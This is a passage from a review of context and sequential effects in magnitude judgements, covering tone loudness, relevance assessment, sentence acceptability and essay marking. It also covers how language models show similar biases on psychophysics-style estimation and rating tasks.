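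Jesteadt and colleagues suggested that listeners attend to a band of levels 10 to 15 decibels wide, usually near the last tone, and use the ratio rule only when the last tone and the new one both fall inside it. Petrov and Anderson's later model could explain the same result through memory. In their model, people compare each item with one of several remembered reference points, and are more likely to pick one that is recent or similar to the item. The last tone would then serve as the reference mainly when the new tone is similar to it.

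### The memory model

Lockhead and King proposed that each new tone shifts towards the memory of the last one:

R = S + a(M − S)

S is the current tone, M is the remembered value of the previous tone, and a sets the strength of the shift. If a is 0, the previous tone has no effect. The listener remembers the shifted value, so it becomes M on the next trial.

Suppose a is 0.25, the scale runs from 1 to 10, and a listener who remembers the last tone as a 7 now hears a 2 twice in a row.

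1. The listener hears the first 2 as 2 + 0.25 × (7 − 2) = 3.25, and remembers it as 3.25.
2. The listener hears the second 2 as 2 + 0.25 × (3.25 − 2) = 2.31.
3. The judged ratio is 2.31/3.25 = 0.71, although the tones are identical.

If the listener remembers a 4 and then hears a 9 twice, the values are 7.75 and 8.69, and the ratio is 1.12. The model therefore predicts that soft repeats seem softer and loud repeats seem louder, as Lockhead and King found. But it does not explain the full size of the effect. On a scale from 1 to 10, no value of a between 0 and 1 gives a ratio for identical tones below about 0.5 or above about 1.5, so chance or a process outside this equation must contribute to the means of 0.3 and 2.35.

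The equation also produces only assimilation. To explain contrast with older tones, Lockhead and King suggested that people adjust their use of the numbers. Suppose a listener hears a 9 and then a 5, which seems like a 6 because of the 9. The feedback says 5, so the listener concludes that their numbers are running high and lowers them. The next answer is then too low, which is a shift away from the 9 two trials earlier. Because contrast lasts for several trials, Lockhead and King assumed that people adjust to a running average:

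R = S + a(M − S) + b(A − P)

A is the average of all the tones in memory, P is the average of those from two to six trials back, and b sets the strength of the adjustment. After a run of loud tones, P is higher than A, so the answer falls. Lockhead and King fitted a version of this equation to data from four listeners who did magnitude estimation with feedback. The standardized weight of the previous answer was between 0.16 and 0.41, and the weight of the tones two to six trials back was between −0.06 and −0.08. Contrast was consistent but much weaker than assimilation.

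### How far back the effects reach

Jesteadt and colleagues argued that only the previous trial directly affects the current answer. In their regressions, adding the previous tone or the previous answer raised the correlation with the current answer by 0.03 to 0.06 on average, while adding any earlier trial raised it by 0.002 or less. If each answer influences the next, a tone from two trials back can still affect the current answer through the answer in between, even if the listener has forgotten the tone.

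This evidence does not rule out contrast with older tones. A standardized weight of −0.07, typical of Lockhead and King's four listeners, would explain only about half a percentage point more of the variance, so it would hardly raise the correlation. The effect of each answer on the next would not produce this contrast. With Jesteadt and colleagues' average coefficients, a tone shifts the next answer towards itself and shifts the following answer less in the same direction. This predicts weak assimilation two trials back, where Holland and Lockhead had found contrast.

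Some effects last much longer than six trials. Lockhead and King describe an experiment by Ward and Lockhead in which listeners gave 500 answers on one day and the next day judged a set of tones that was 5 decibels louder or softer. The experimenters did not tell them about the change. Errors from the first day's scale were generally still visible in the last 200 answers of the second day, even with feedback on every trial.

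Jesteadt and colleagues broke the link between trials by presenting tones in pairs and playing five random "erase" tones between one pair and the next. Answers within a pair were still correlated, but the first answer in each pair was no longer significantly correlated with the last tone of the previous pair or the answer to it. The erase tones may themselves have shifted judgements, but because they were random, this would add noise rather than a consistent bias. Jesteadt and colleagues considered the procedure too slow and difficult, and preferred to correct for the previous trial statistically.

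### Earlier items or earlier answers

Listeners usually give a loud tone a high number, so it's hard to tell whether their next answer shifts towards the loudness of that tone or towards the number they gave it. The same problem arises when language models grade items in batches.

In Jesteadt and colleagues' data, the sign of the previous tone's regression coefficient depended on whether they included the previous answer in the regression. The coefficient was +0.050 without the previous answer, which suggests assimilation, and −0.052 with it, which suggests contrast.

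DeCarlo and Cross (1990), in *Sequential Effects in Magnitude Scaling*, showed that the negative sign can appear even if the previous tone has no effect of its own. Suppose that part of each error carries over to the next trial, perhaps because the listener's attention or use of numbers drifts slowly. To predict the next error, a regression needs the last error, which is the last answer minus the part of it that the last tone explains. The last tone therefore enters the equation with a minus sign:

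log R(now) = b log S(now) + r [log R(last) − b log S(last)]

Here r is the share of the error that carries over, and the coefficient of the previous tone is −rb. In Jesteadt and colleagues' data, r was about 0.38 and b about 0.27, so carried-over errors alone would give a coefficient of −0.10. The actual coefficient was −0.05. The difference is a small pull towards the previous tone, so the apparent contrast was compatible with weak assimilation.

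DeCarlo and Cross then tried to change the carry-over. In one experiment, eight students judged tones in two sessions of 200 trials. In one session they compared every tone with a single reference tone they chose themselves, and in the other they compared each tone with the one before. Three further experiments used other responses or stimuli.

| Task | People | Carry-over, fixed reference | Carry-over, previous trial as reference |
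|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers for tones | 8 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Line lengths for tones | 8 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| Numbers for bursts of noise | 52, in two groups | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| Numbers for the area of circles | 18, in two groups | 0.04 | 0.35 |

A fixed reference reduced the carry-over in every task. The carry-over almost disappeared for circles, where the experimenter chose the middle-sized circle as the standard, but DeCarlo and Cross could not tell whether this was due to the standard or to better memory for things people see. In the experiment where people gave numbers to tones, the direct effect of the previous tone hardly changed (0.084 with a fixed reference and 0.096 without). A fixed reference therefore seems to stop errors from building up from one answer to the next, but to reduce the direct effect of the previous tone much less.

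None of the four experiments included people who judged without any instruction about a reference. The closest comparison is a 1987 experiment by Ward, which DeCarlo and Cross reanalysed. The coefficient for the previous answer was still 0.39 when listeners received absolute magnitude estimation instructions, which tell them to ignore earlier trials, and 0.54 when they were told to keep the ratio to the previous trial.

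The experiments also help explain why the previous answer affects the current one. People who are unsure may choose a number close to their last one. If so, they rely less on what they hear, and the coefficients of both the current and the previous tone should shrink as the coefficient of the previous answer grows. If people instead use the last tone and its number together as a reference, the coefficients of the previous tone and the previous answer should both grow in size, with opposite signs. When DeCarlo and Cross told the eight students to use the previous trial, the coefficient of the previous answer rose from 0.25 to 0.54 and that of the previous tone went from −0.07 to −0.17. This supports the explanation that people use the last trial as a reference, although some may also repeat numbers when they are unsure.

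### Evidence from vision and time

Vision researchers call the influence of recent trials serial dependence, and have studied it with larger datasets. Sadil, Cowell and Huber (2023), in *The push–pull of serial dependence effects*, collected 24,240 judgements of the tilt of faint striped patterns from 16 people. If the previous pattern and the previous answer have opposite effects, analysing either one alone can show no effect. Sadil and colleagues therefore compared trials that followed an accurate answer with trials that followed an error in either direction. Answers shifted towards the previous answer and away from the previous pattern. One of four older datasets gave the same result, while the other three were too small to separate the two effects. In simulations, separating them reliably took about 10,000 trials.

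Gallagher and Benton (2024), in *Characterizing serial dependence as an attraction to prior response*, separated the effect of the previous pattern from that of the previous answer. Whenever a person's answer was wrong by 10 to 30 degrees, the program set the next pattern halfway between the previous pattern and the previous answer. If the pattern was at 0 degrees and the person answered 20, the next pattern was at 10, so an error towards 20 would be a shift towards the previous answer and an error towards 0 a shift towards the previous pattern. The 16 people in the analysis erred towards the previous answer. On these trials, a pull towards the answer looks the same as a push away from the pattern. But on ordinary trials, where the previous pattern and answer usually lay on the same side, people's answers shifted towards both, so Gallagher and Benton concluded that the attraction was to the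 previous answer.

DeCarlo and Cross's warning applies to these studies too. Someone whose errors stay clockwise for a few trials will seem to move towards the previous answer and away from the previous pattern. The warning also applies to *Serial dependence in estimates of the monetary value of coins*, in which people estimated the number or total value of coins. Their estimates seemed to shift towards the previous display, but the effect reversed once the regression included the previous answer, as had happened with tones. In *A dynamic theory of proportional judgment*, an older regression model gave a large contrast effect for length, heaviness and roughness, but a model that allowed for carried-over errors gave little or no effect of the previous stimulus.

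Changing the task on the previous trial gives evidence that does not depend on these regressions. In *The impact of task measurements on sequential dependence*, 24 people decided whether intervals were short or long. After reproducing a long interval, they were equally likely to call an interval of 987 milliseconds short or long. After reproducing a short one, this point was at 1,111 milliseconds, so their judgements had shifted towards the previous duration. But when the previous trial had asked about direction instead of time, exposure to its duration made almost no difference (1,124 and 1,114 milliseconds). *Perceptual decisions are biased toward relevant prior choices* likewise found no pull from the location of earlier items that people had seen but whose location they had not judged.

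Features that people are not judging can still affect their judgements. Fornaciai, Togoli and Collignon (2026), in *Cross-dimension serial dependence effects between numerosity and duration*, showed 28 people rapid sequences of dots and asked for either the average number of dots or the duration. The duration of one sequence influenced estimates of the number of dots in the next, and the number of dots influenced later estimates of duration. Longer sequences could also raise estimates of the number of dots in those same sequences, so some of this influence may have come through the previous answer.

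## People grading sentences, documents and essays

No instrument measures a document's relevance or an essay's quality in the way that a tone's level or a triangle's area can be measured. Researchers can still change the context and see how far people's scores move, but they can't plot the scores against a physical scale to find an exponent, or tell which of two contexts produced the more accurate score. If a text gets a higher mark after weak texts than after strong ones, the first mark may be too high, the second too low, or both.

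### Documents and essays in sequence

To test search engines, developers have assessors judge how relevant documents are to a search request. In *The effect of threshold priming and need for cognition on relevance calibration*, Scholer, Kelly and colleagues (2013) treated the first documents an assessor judged as a possible anchor and examined how their relevance affected the assessor's later labels. According to the summary in *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (2024), which tests language models for the same effect, assessors tended to score later documents higher when the earlier ones were of relatively low quality.

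This is a contrast effect in the same direction as the one Foley and colleagues found, in which people who saw small triangles first gave higher numbers afterwards. The explanation may be similar. An assessor who has seen only poor documents may call the best of them relevant, and must then give at least that label to anything better. The term "threshold priming" refers to the idea that early documents set the threshold for later ones.

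Carterette and Soboroff had earlier noticed a different pattern, in which documents judged one after the other tended to get the same label. This looks like assimilation to the previous item. The two findings are compatible, since people's judgements of tones also move towards the last tone and away from older ones. But the evidence for assimilation is weaker here, because neighbouring documents in a list may really be alike, and Carterette and Soboroff did not compare their labels with labels that assessors gave the same documents without those neighbours.

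Daly and Dickson-Markman reported a contrast effect in essay marking in 1982, with readers rating an average essay lower after strong essays than after weak ones. Coursework markers know that their standards can shift, and some institutions try to limit this with detailed criteria for each grade or with exercises in which markers align their scores. A marker without such criteria probably compares each essay with the ones they remember. As they forget the early essays, their standard can drift even if they are trying to be consistent.

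### Sentences compared with a reference sentence

Linguists often ask people how acceptable a sentence sounds and use the answers as evidence about grammar. In 1996, Bard, Robertson and Sorace proposed collecting these judgements by magnitude estimation. Keller (2003), in *A Psychophysical Law for Linguistic Judgments*, describes the underlying argument that researchers can measure acceptability in the same way as brightness or loudness.

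In a typical experiment, the standard is a slightly odd sentence such as "What do you wonder whether Mary bought?" Linguists often call this sentence itself the modulus. People then judge how acceptable other sentences are relative to it, for example twice as acceptable. The method appealed to researchers mainly because it allowed finer distinctions. Bard and colleagues found that people tended to distinguish more than seven levels of acceptability when they could use any number, so a seven-point scale might force them to give the same score to sentences they could tell apart.

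Supporters of magnitude estimation knew that acceptability has no physical measure, so they had people express the same judgements in another way, for example by drawing longer lines for more acceptable sentences, and checked whether the lines and the numbers agreed. Agreement shows that people are consistent, but it does not rule out context effects, because the same earlier sentences could shift both sets of answers.

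The instructions also assume that one sentence can be "twice as acceptable" as another. Such a ratio needs a zero point, and it is hard to say what a sentence with zero acceptability would be.

Psychophysicists can test whether people really work with ratios. If listeners do, making a tone twice as loud and then making the result three times as loud should lead to the same tone as tripling first and doubling second. Making the original six times as loud in one step should also lead to that tone. Weskott and Fanselow, in *On the Informativity of Different Measures of Linguistic Acceptability*, describe an experiment from 2000 in which Ellermeier and Faulhammer gave listeners such instructions. The order of the two steps made no difference, but two steps did not give the same result as one. The listeners were therefore consistent in how they doubled and tripled loudness, but they weren't multiplying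 it by 2 and by 3.

Sprouse reported in 2011 that acceptability judgements of sentences fail even the first test, in which only the order changes. In earlier work he had found that the intervals between people's numbers were irregular, although they should be regular if people measure every sentence in units of the reference sentence. The data looked more like ratings on a five- or seven-point scale. People also used their free choice of numbers to separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, although nobody had asked them to. This evidence suggests that people do not treat the reference sentence as a unit of measurement.

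Weskott and Fanselow, in *Variance and Informativity in Different Measures of Linguistic Acceptability*, cite Sprouse's finding that a different reference sentence changed the rank order of the sentence types. This is more serious than the usual effect with tones and weights, where a new standard changes the ratios between answers but not their order. The order may change because people read the reference sentence repeatedly, which may make sentences with a similar structure easier to process. A linguist who uses only one reference sentence could therefore mistake its effect for a fact about grammar.

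### Magnitude estimation against simpler scales

Weskott and Fanselow tested whether the extra detail is worth having by asking German students to judge the same sentences by different methods. German allows both "that the president has received the sheikh" and a version with the object in front of the subject, but people find the second less acceptable. Two groups of 48 students judged such sentences in two sessions, two weeks apart. Both groups gave yes-or-no judgements in one session. In the other session, the first group used a seven-point scale and the second used magnitude estimation. Each student in the second group chose a number for the reference sentence, which was slightly odd and stayed the same throughout.

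Weskott and Fanselow then calculated the percentage of the variance in the scores that was due to word order. This percentage should be higher for a method that captures more information about the sentences and lower for one that adds noise. They repeated the calculation with each half of the students. The last column of the table gives the change for indirect objects, in percentage points.

| Method | Direct object first | Indirect object first | Change in each half of the sample |
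|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, first group | 95.3% | 91.0% | −8.4, +0.9 |
| Yes or no, second group | 95.3% | 83.1% | −39.5, +1.7 |
| Seven-point scale | 95.8% | 92.4% | +1.8, −2.9 |
| Magnitude estimation | 98.1% | 95.9% | −25.8, −11.4 |

With all the students, magnitude estimation scored 2.3 points higher than the seven-point scale for direct objects and 3.5 points higher for indirect objects, differences that Weskott and Fanselow did not consider substantive. With half the students, its score dropped much more than the seven-point scale's did. They concluded that the free choice of numbers adds noise, which a large sample averages out. The table supports this for the comparison with the seven-point scale, but not for the comparison with yes-or-no answers, because the largest drop occurred in one half of the second yes-or-no group, a result Weskott and Fanselow set aside.

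The percentages are so high because each sentence's score is averaged over many people, which hides the differences between people. In a third experiment, 24 students judged three word orders both on a seven-point scale and by magnitude estimation. The averages for each sentence were again almost identical in their results for the two methods. When Weskott and Fanselow analysed the averages for each person instead, word order explained 79.3% of the variance on the seven-point scale but only 54.4% in magnitude estimation.

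This fits what is known about tones. Weskott and Fanselow had divided every answer by the number the student gave to the reference sentence. This removed differences in the students' units, but it could not remove differences in how widely they spread their numbers. For example, one student may give a good sentence twice the number they gave the reference sentence, while another gives it ten times the number.

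Larger comparisons also show no advantage for magnitude estimation. Across 148 contrasts between sentences published in the journal *Linguistic Inquiry*, there was a significant difference in the expected direction for 127 with magnitude estimation, 130 with ratings on a fixed scale, and 140 with a forced choice between the two sentences. The forced choice can detect a small difference because people see both sentences together, but it doesn't measure its size.

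None of these comparisons shows whether a reference sentence is better than no reference, because the fixed scales also differ from magnitude estimation in other ways. A seven-point scale has labelled end points and does not allow extreme numbers.

### Relevance without a standard

Turpin, Scholer and colleagues (2015) applied magnitude estimation to documents in *The Benefits of Magnitude Estimation Relevance Assessments for Information Retrieval Evaluation*. Maddalena, Mizzaro and colleagues published an extended version of that work in *On Crowdsourcing Relevance Magnitudes for Information Retrieval Evaluation*. They paid 1,481 online workers to judge 4,269 documents on 18 search topics. A worker read eight documents on a topic, one at a time and in random order, and could score each with any number above zero. Every document got at least ten scores, for a total of more than 50,000.

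Maddalena and colleagues gave the workers no fixed standard because they were concerned that a fixed first number would make answers cluster. They told workers to score each document relative to the previous one, so a document half as relevant would get half the score. In DeCarlo and Cross's experiment with tones, a similar instruction doubled the carry-over of errors from one answer to the next. Maddalena and colleagues relied on the random order to prevent a consistent bias and did not measure the effect of order.

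Many workers didn't follow the ratio instruction closely. One gave 54 to the first document and 76 to the second, which would make the second 1.407 times as relevant. People probably can't perceive relevance that precisely. Maddalena and colleagues checked whether each score formed a simple ratio with at least one earlier score in the set. Of the 7,059 sets, 4,806 passed when a simple ratio could have two significant figures, and 3,591, or about half, passed when it could have only one. Even the lower count may overstate how often workers followed the instruction, because a worker who ignored it and rated documents from 1 to 10 would often produce simple ratios by accident, such as a 4 followed by an 8.

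The scores nevertheless put documents in a sensible order. They agreed with experts' yes-or-no judgements on 86% of pairs and with other experts' four-level grades on 80%, while the two sets of expert judgements agreed with each other on 85%. About half of the sets matched the expert order perfectly, partly because workers could not finish a set until they had scored a document known to be highly relevant above one known to be irrelevant. Every set included one of each, and in 2,376 sets these two were the only documents with four-level grades, so agreement with those grades was guaranteed.

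The two known documents also ensured every worker saw both ends of the range, which should limit threshold priming. But a worker could still see several poor documents before the first good one, and the other six documents differed between sets.

That matters because Maddalena and colleagues put everyone's scores on a common scale by dividing each score by the geometric mean of the worker's eight scores and multiplying it by the mean for the topic. This makes scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 equivalent to scores of 10, 20, 30 and 40, which is right if two workers differ only in their unit. But it can also create a contrast effect that was not in the worker's own scores. Suppose a worker always gives 10 to relevant documents and 1 to irrelevant ones. In a set with one relevant document, the geometric mean is 1.33, and in a set with seven it is 7.5. The same relevant document then gets a corrected score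 5.6 times as high in the first set as in the second. Using many different sets reduces this problem, but the corrected scores still depend on the other documents.

A common reference avoids the problem in principle, because everyone's scores for the same document can set the unit. Maddalena and colleagues tried this by using the two known documents to correct the scores, but the result agreed less well with the experts than the correction based on all eight documents. This is probably because an average of two scores is noisier than an average of eight, so an error on either reference document affects every other score in the set. Workers also did not know that these two documents were special, so the documents were not standards in the usual sense.

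### What the spread of the numbers means

Maddalena and colleagues did obtain one kind of information that a fixed scale cannot provide. In half of the sets, the known relevant document got at least five times the score of the irrelevant one, and in the other half it got less. They interpreted this variation as a difference in how large a gap people perceive between relevant and irrelevant documents.

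But it could also be a difference in how people use numbers. Some workers said they had given tiny scores to irrelevant documents because they were not allowed to use zero, which made the ratios enormous. Mellers and Birnbaum separated perception from the use of numbers by asking people to compare dot patterns in pairs. Maddalena and colleagues had no such comparison for documents, so they couldn't tell whether a worker saw a large difference or tended to use large numbers.

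The spread affects how search engines are ranked. Researchers often rate a search engine by adding up the relevance of its first ten results, giving less weight to results lower down, and comparing the total with the best possible one. When Maddalena and colleagues used magnitude estimates in place of the experts' yes-or-no judgements, the ranking of 129 search systems changed considerably, with a Kendall's tau of 0.68 between the two rankings. In a simulation with 100 artificial systems, the tau between rankings based on magnitude estimates and on four-level grades was only 0.15.

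The numbers assigned to the grades can cause part of such a change on their own. Replacing the grades 0, 1, 2 and 3 with 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 reduced tau to 0.72 in the same simulation, although the documents stayed in the same order. Stretching the scale gives more weight to a few highly relevant documents, which favours systems that find them. A context effect that stretches scores unevenly could therefore change a leaderboard even if it never changes the order of the texts.

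Maddalena and colleagues also read 34 documents on which the workers and the experts disagreed strongly. They found that the experts were clearly wrong in 14 cases and the workers in nine. They could not decide the other 11 because the search request was ambiguous. One request asked for documents about poaching in wildlife preserves and also mentioned preventive measures by local authorities, but did not say whether measures outside the preserves counted. Expert grades are therefore human judgements too, and the experts had usually read other documents before giving them.

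## Language models given tasks from psychophysics

Length has a right answer, unlike relevance, so an experimenter can tell whether an estimate is too high or too low. In *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025) gave language models four tasks with right answers, which they call BayesBench. In one task, a model is given a line with a marker on it and estimates the marker's position as a number from 0 to 1. In the others, it estimates the ratio of a shorter line to a longer one, the straight-line distance between the two ends of a winding path, and the length of a conversation from part of its transcript. The conversations are presented only as text, and the other items as text, images or both.

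The design resembles batch grading. Each task has three sessions, one each for short, medium and long items. The ranges overlap, so the same value can be among the highest in one session and among the lowest in another. Every prompt includes earlier trials from the session, along with the model's own answers. Ma and colleagues tested nine models, all from 2025 or earlier, and asked for a number without reasoning. Reasoning cannot be switched off in GPT-5 Mini, so they set it to the lowest level.

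### The Bayesian observer

Ma and colleagues compared the models' answers with those of a Bayesian observer, a hypothetical judge who combines an uncertain impression of the item with a prior, which is what the judge expects before seeing it. In these sessions, the prior would centre on the range of items seen so far. The estimate is a weighted average:

estimate = w × item + (1 − w) × prior mean

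Suppose w is 0.7. The observer judges an item of 7 as 0.7 × 7 + 0.3 × 5 = 6.4 when the prior mean is 5, and as 0.7 × 7 + 0.3 × 8 = 7.3 when it is 8.

The best weights depend on how reliable the two sources are. *Past visual experiences weigh in on body size estimation*, a study of how people rate bodies, explains that each weight should be proportional to 1 divided by the variance of its source. If the impression has a variance of 3 and the prior a variance of 7, w is (1/3)/(1/3 + 1/7), or 0.7. Using the prior then reduces the observer's average squared error from 3 to 2.1, because the estimates vary less, which more than offsets their bias towards the middle.

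The Bayesian observer therefore predicts assimilation to the set, whereas range-frequency theory predicts contrast, so the direction of a shift helps to tell the two accounts apart. Direction alone is not enough, because a judge who copies earlier answers would also assimilate. *A linear perception-action mapping accounts for response range-dependent biases in heading estimation* adds the complication that people's estimates of their direction of travel depended on the range of responses open to them. Standard Bayesian observers could not explain this because they leave out the step from what people perceive to what they report.

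Ma and colleagues also fitted a sequential observer, which updates its prior after every item. If each estimate becomes the next prior mean and w stays fixed, the formula is the same as Lockhead and King's memory equation for tones, with a equal to 0.3. Thurley (2016), in *Magnitude Estimation with Noisy Integrators Linked by an Adaptive Reference*, uses the same rule to model how people reproduce time intervals. With a weight of 0.7 on the current item, the three items before it get weights of 0.21, 0.063 and 0.019, starting with the most recent. All the weights are positive, so this observer cannot produce the contrast with older items that human listeners show.

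### What BayesBench found

In one of the line-ratio experiments, Llama 4 Maverick's answers moved towards the centre of the range, as the Bayesian observer model predicts. Ma and colleagues show these answers beside a similar graph of typical human responses. They adapted that graph from Thurley, but Thurley's graph of the effect plots simulated answers.

A model's estimates can be pulled towards the centre even if earlier trials in the session have no influence. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models made rough estimates of real-world quantities, and all of them overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones. A model that generally gives middling answers would look like a Bayesian observer in any single session. The overlapping ranges could separate the two explanations, because only a prior that follows the session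 would give the same line a higher estimate among long lines than among short ones. Ma and colleagues do not report figures for that comparison. They also varied the number of earlier trials between 3 and 20, but do not report separate figures for each number, and they give no result for a test that reversed the order of the items.

Their main evidence comes from changes in the weight on the prior. They fitted the weighted average to each model's answers in a basic condition and in five others, each of which should make a Bayesian observer rely more on the prior. Two added a hint to the prompt, one warning that the data were noisy and the other giving the range of recent values. Two blurred the images, and the last provided a longer history. For each of the five conditions, a model scored +1 if the weight on the prior rose or stayed the same and −1 if it fell, but 0 if the weight exceeded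 0.9, because its answers then hardly depended on the item. The score for each task therefore runs from −5 to 5, and the last column of the table gives the total for the three tasks.

| Model | Maze | Marker | Lines | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 1.9 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 11.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3.3 | 4.4 | 3.2 | 10.9 |
| GPT-4o | 1.5 | 4.5 | 0.8 | 6.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.0 | 5.0 | 1.5 | 6.5 |
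| Phi 4 Multimodal | 1.8 | 1.3 | 2.4 | 5.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 32B | 0.5 | 5.0 | −2.0 | 3.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 3.4 |
| Mistral 24B | −0.9 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.3 | −1.3 | 1.7 | 0.7 |

Of the 27 task scores, 23 are positive, so the models usually changed in the expected direction. But the scoring is generous, because it counts no change as +1. A model that read every value perfectly would put no weight on the prior in any condition and still score 5. This may have helped GPT-5 Mini, which was almost perfect on text. The scores also ignore the size of each change, and the longer history contributes only one of the five signs. Its effect can be determined from the scores only in the four cells that scored 5.0, because that score requires all five signs to be positive. In those cells, the longer history did not reduce the weight on the prior.

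The hints about range had a clearer effect. A prompt might state that ten previous values lay between 0.1 and 0.3. Ma and colleagues found that such ranges strongly affected the estimates, and that deliberately misleading ranges increased the errors. When the prompt stated a range, the answers also fitted the sequential observer less well, as if the models were relying on the range instead of the trials. Numbers in the instructions can therefore act as anchors even when the item is fully visible and has a right answer.

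Accuracy did not stop a model from being influenced by irrelevant information either. In the maze task, GPT-5 Mini's error was 1% of the error from always guessing the middle of the range when it was given text, and 20% when it was given images. If those errors were random and independent, the best combined estimate would give the image a weight of about 0.25%. The image affected the model's combined answers more than it should have.

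Ma and colleagues also asked people to do the tasks online. The best models were about as accurate as the people, or more accurate. But people did only two of the altered conditions, blurred images and a longer history, so there is no full human score to compare with those in the table.

### The same sums of money, alone and together

Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, directly measured the effect of context on a power-law exponent. They asked models how it would feel to win or lose between £0.20 and £12, on a scale from −50 to +50. These ratings have no right answer, but the amounts are known, so they could fit a power law as Stevens did for loudness. Two models rated 20 wins and 20 losses in three ways: each in a fresh context, one at a time with their earlier ratings visible, and all in one prompt. The table gives the exponents for wins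 from one of these models, Kimi K2.5, with ratings calculated from the fitted curves.

| Presentation | Exponent | Rating of a £1 win | Rating of a £12 win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh context | 0.20 | 18 | 30 |
| Earlier ratings in view | 0.56 | 11 | 44 |
| All in one prompt | 0.96 | 5 | 50 |

Context lowered Kimi's ratings of small wins and raised its ratings of large ones, the opposite of a pull towards the average of the set. Kimi seems to have spread its ratings over the scale when it was given the whole range. Range-frequency theory combines this tendency with a second one, equal use of all parts of the scale, which Kimi did not show. A £2 win is 58% of the way from the largest loss to the largest win, but 74% of the other outcomes lie below it, so equal use would have pushed its rating higher. When Kimi rated everything together, its fitted rating for £2 was 59% of the way up the scale,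 almost exactly the win's position in the range.

The second model, GPT-5 Nano, had exponents of 0.16 to 0.17 in a fresh context and 0.98 when it rated everything together, but its fitted rating for a £12 win fell from about 40 to 18, so it did not spread its answers over the whole scale. When rating everything together, it sometimes repeated the amount, such as 12 for £12, which produces an exponent of 1 without any judgement of feeling. Marks and Vollberg reached the same conclusions after removing these answers. They also note that writing a whole list of ratings at once could encourage a model to space them evenly. The condition with earlier ratings in view avoids this problem, and the exponents rose there too, to between 0.34 and 0.56 across both models. In a second experiment, with rises and falls in share prices, the exponents were again lowest in a fresh context (0.26 to 0.43), higher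 with earlier ratings in view (0.52 to 0.68) and highest when everything was rated together (0.98 to 0.99).

### Weber's law inside the models

The low exponents in a fresh context might suggest that models store numbers on a compressed scale. Psychologists have long suspected that people do, because of Weber's law, which holds that the smallest difference people can notice is proportional to the size of what they are judging. Someone who can just tell 100 grams from 120 has a Weber fraction of 0.2 and needs a difference of 40 grams at 200.

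Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, looked for such a scale in hidden states, the lists of values that a model computes at each layer as it processes text. He put 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 into short sentences and measured how far apart their hidden states were. On a logarithmic scale, 10 is as far from 100 as 100 is from 1,000, whereas on a linear scale the second gap is ten times as wide. The logarithmic pattern fitted better in all 16 main layers he analysed, for numbers, durations and distances, in both his main models (Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B). In the best layers for numbers in Llama, it explained 83% to 88% of the variation in distance between hidden states, against 14% to 32% for the linear pattern.

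Despite this orderly arrangement, the models often failed to choose the larger of two quantities, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". Llama was right 78.5% of the time and Mistral 74.8%. Llama followed Weber's law, with accuracy rising from 75% when one number was 5% larger than the other to 89% when it was three times as large. Its Weber fraction was 0.20, within the usual human range of 0.10 to 0.25, although the confidence interval runs from 0.04 to 0.36. Mistral's accuracy depended more on the absolute difference. Neither model did better than chance with durations and distances.

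A simpler possible cause of the failure with durations and distances is that the questions mixed units, so a model might have to compare a year with 200 days. Hidden states for equal durations in different units were less alike than those for different durations in the same unit, which suggests that the models had trouble converting. Cacioli had planned to repeat the test in a single unit if this happened, but did not. Mistral also scored 50% on one set of plain digit comparisons because it chose by position, but both models scored above 97% on another set, so the wording of the prompt probably matters.

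Cacioli then altered Llama's hidden states along the direction that tracks size. In an early layer, this changed the probability of an answer by 2.8 percentage points on average, about four times as much as altering them in a random direction. In a late layer, where the logarithmic pattern was strongest, the effect was hardly greater than that of a random change. A model can therefore contain information about size that doesn't affect its answer. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) also found such information in hidden states. A simple formula applied to Mistral's hidden states could recover numbers in scientific papers with a median error of 19%.

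A curve in the answers also doesn't show how a judge stores numbers. Cicchini et al. (2021), in *Uncertainty and prior assumptions rather than innate logarithmic encoding explain nonlinear number*, attribute curved number judgements in people to priors. In Marks and Vollberg's experiment, the same model's exponent rose from about 0.2 to nearly 1, so a fixed internal scale cannot be the whole explanation.

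People and models may also differ in their uncertainty. People's errors grow roughly in proportion to the size of the stimulus, so Bayesian observers rely more on the prior when stimuli are large. In a follow-up, *Same Geometry, Opposite Noise* (2026), Cacioli found that models' hidden states varied less between sentences for larger numbers. The study used five sentences per number, which gives only a rough measure, and variation between sentences is not the same as random error. But if the models' answers follow this pattern, their pull towards the prior should not strengthen with size as it does in people.

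### Odd sentences with and without a scenario

On the Bayesian account, earlier items in BayesBench are useful evidence about the next one because the experimenter draws every item in a session from the same limited range. In a batch of essays assembled at random, a weak essay is no evidence about the quality of the next, so a judge that moves an essay's mark towards the batch average usually adds error. Results on estimating lines and mazes therefore can't establish how a model will grade texts.

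*Finding Sense in Nonsense with Generated Contexts* (Olsen and Padó, 2026) uses a task closer to grading. People and two small models, Phi 4 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B, rated 200 strange sentences, such as "The thunderstorm runs the portrait", from 1 to 7 for how much sense they made. They rated the sentences alone and after a short scenario that one of the models had written to make the sentence meaningful. People's average rating rose from 3.87 to 5.33 with Phi's scenarios and from 3.85 to 5.38 with Llama's. The thunderstorm sentence's rating rose from 1 to 6 after a description of lightning that made the figures in a portrait seem to run.

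Ratings also became compressed when a scenario was added, rising for nonsensical sentences and falling slightly for those that had seemed perfectly sensible. The relation between ratings with and without a scenario was almost identical for Llama and for people, and Phi's had a similar slope but was higher overall. Part of the compression may be a statistical artefact. A sentence first rated 7 could only stay there or fall, and the human raters agreed only weakly (a Kendall's tau of 0.16), so some of the highest first ratings were probably too high by chance.

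The rise in ratings differs from the context effects in batch grading, because a scenario can change what a sentence means, while a neighbouring essay doesn't change the meaning of the next one. A more familiar context effect may be present in the ratings without a scenario, where both models were much harsher than people. The models rated each sentence in a fresh context, but people alternated between bare sentences and sentences with scenarios. Olsen and Padó suggest that this may have prompted people to imagine scenarios for the bare sentences.

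## Experiments that change the items a judge has already seen

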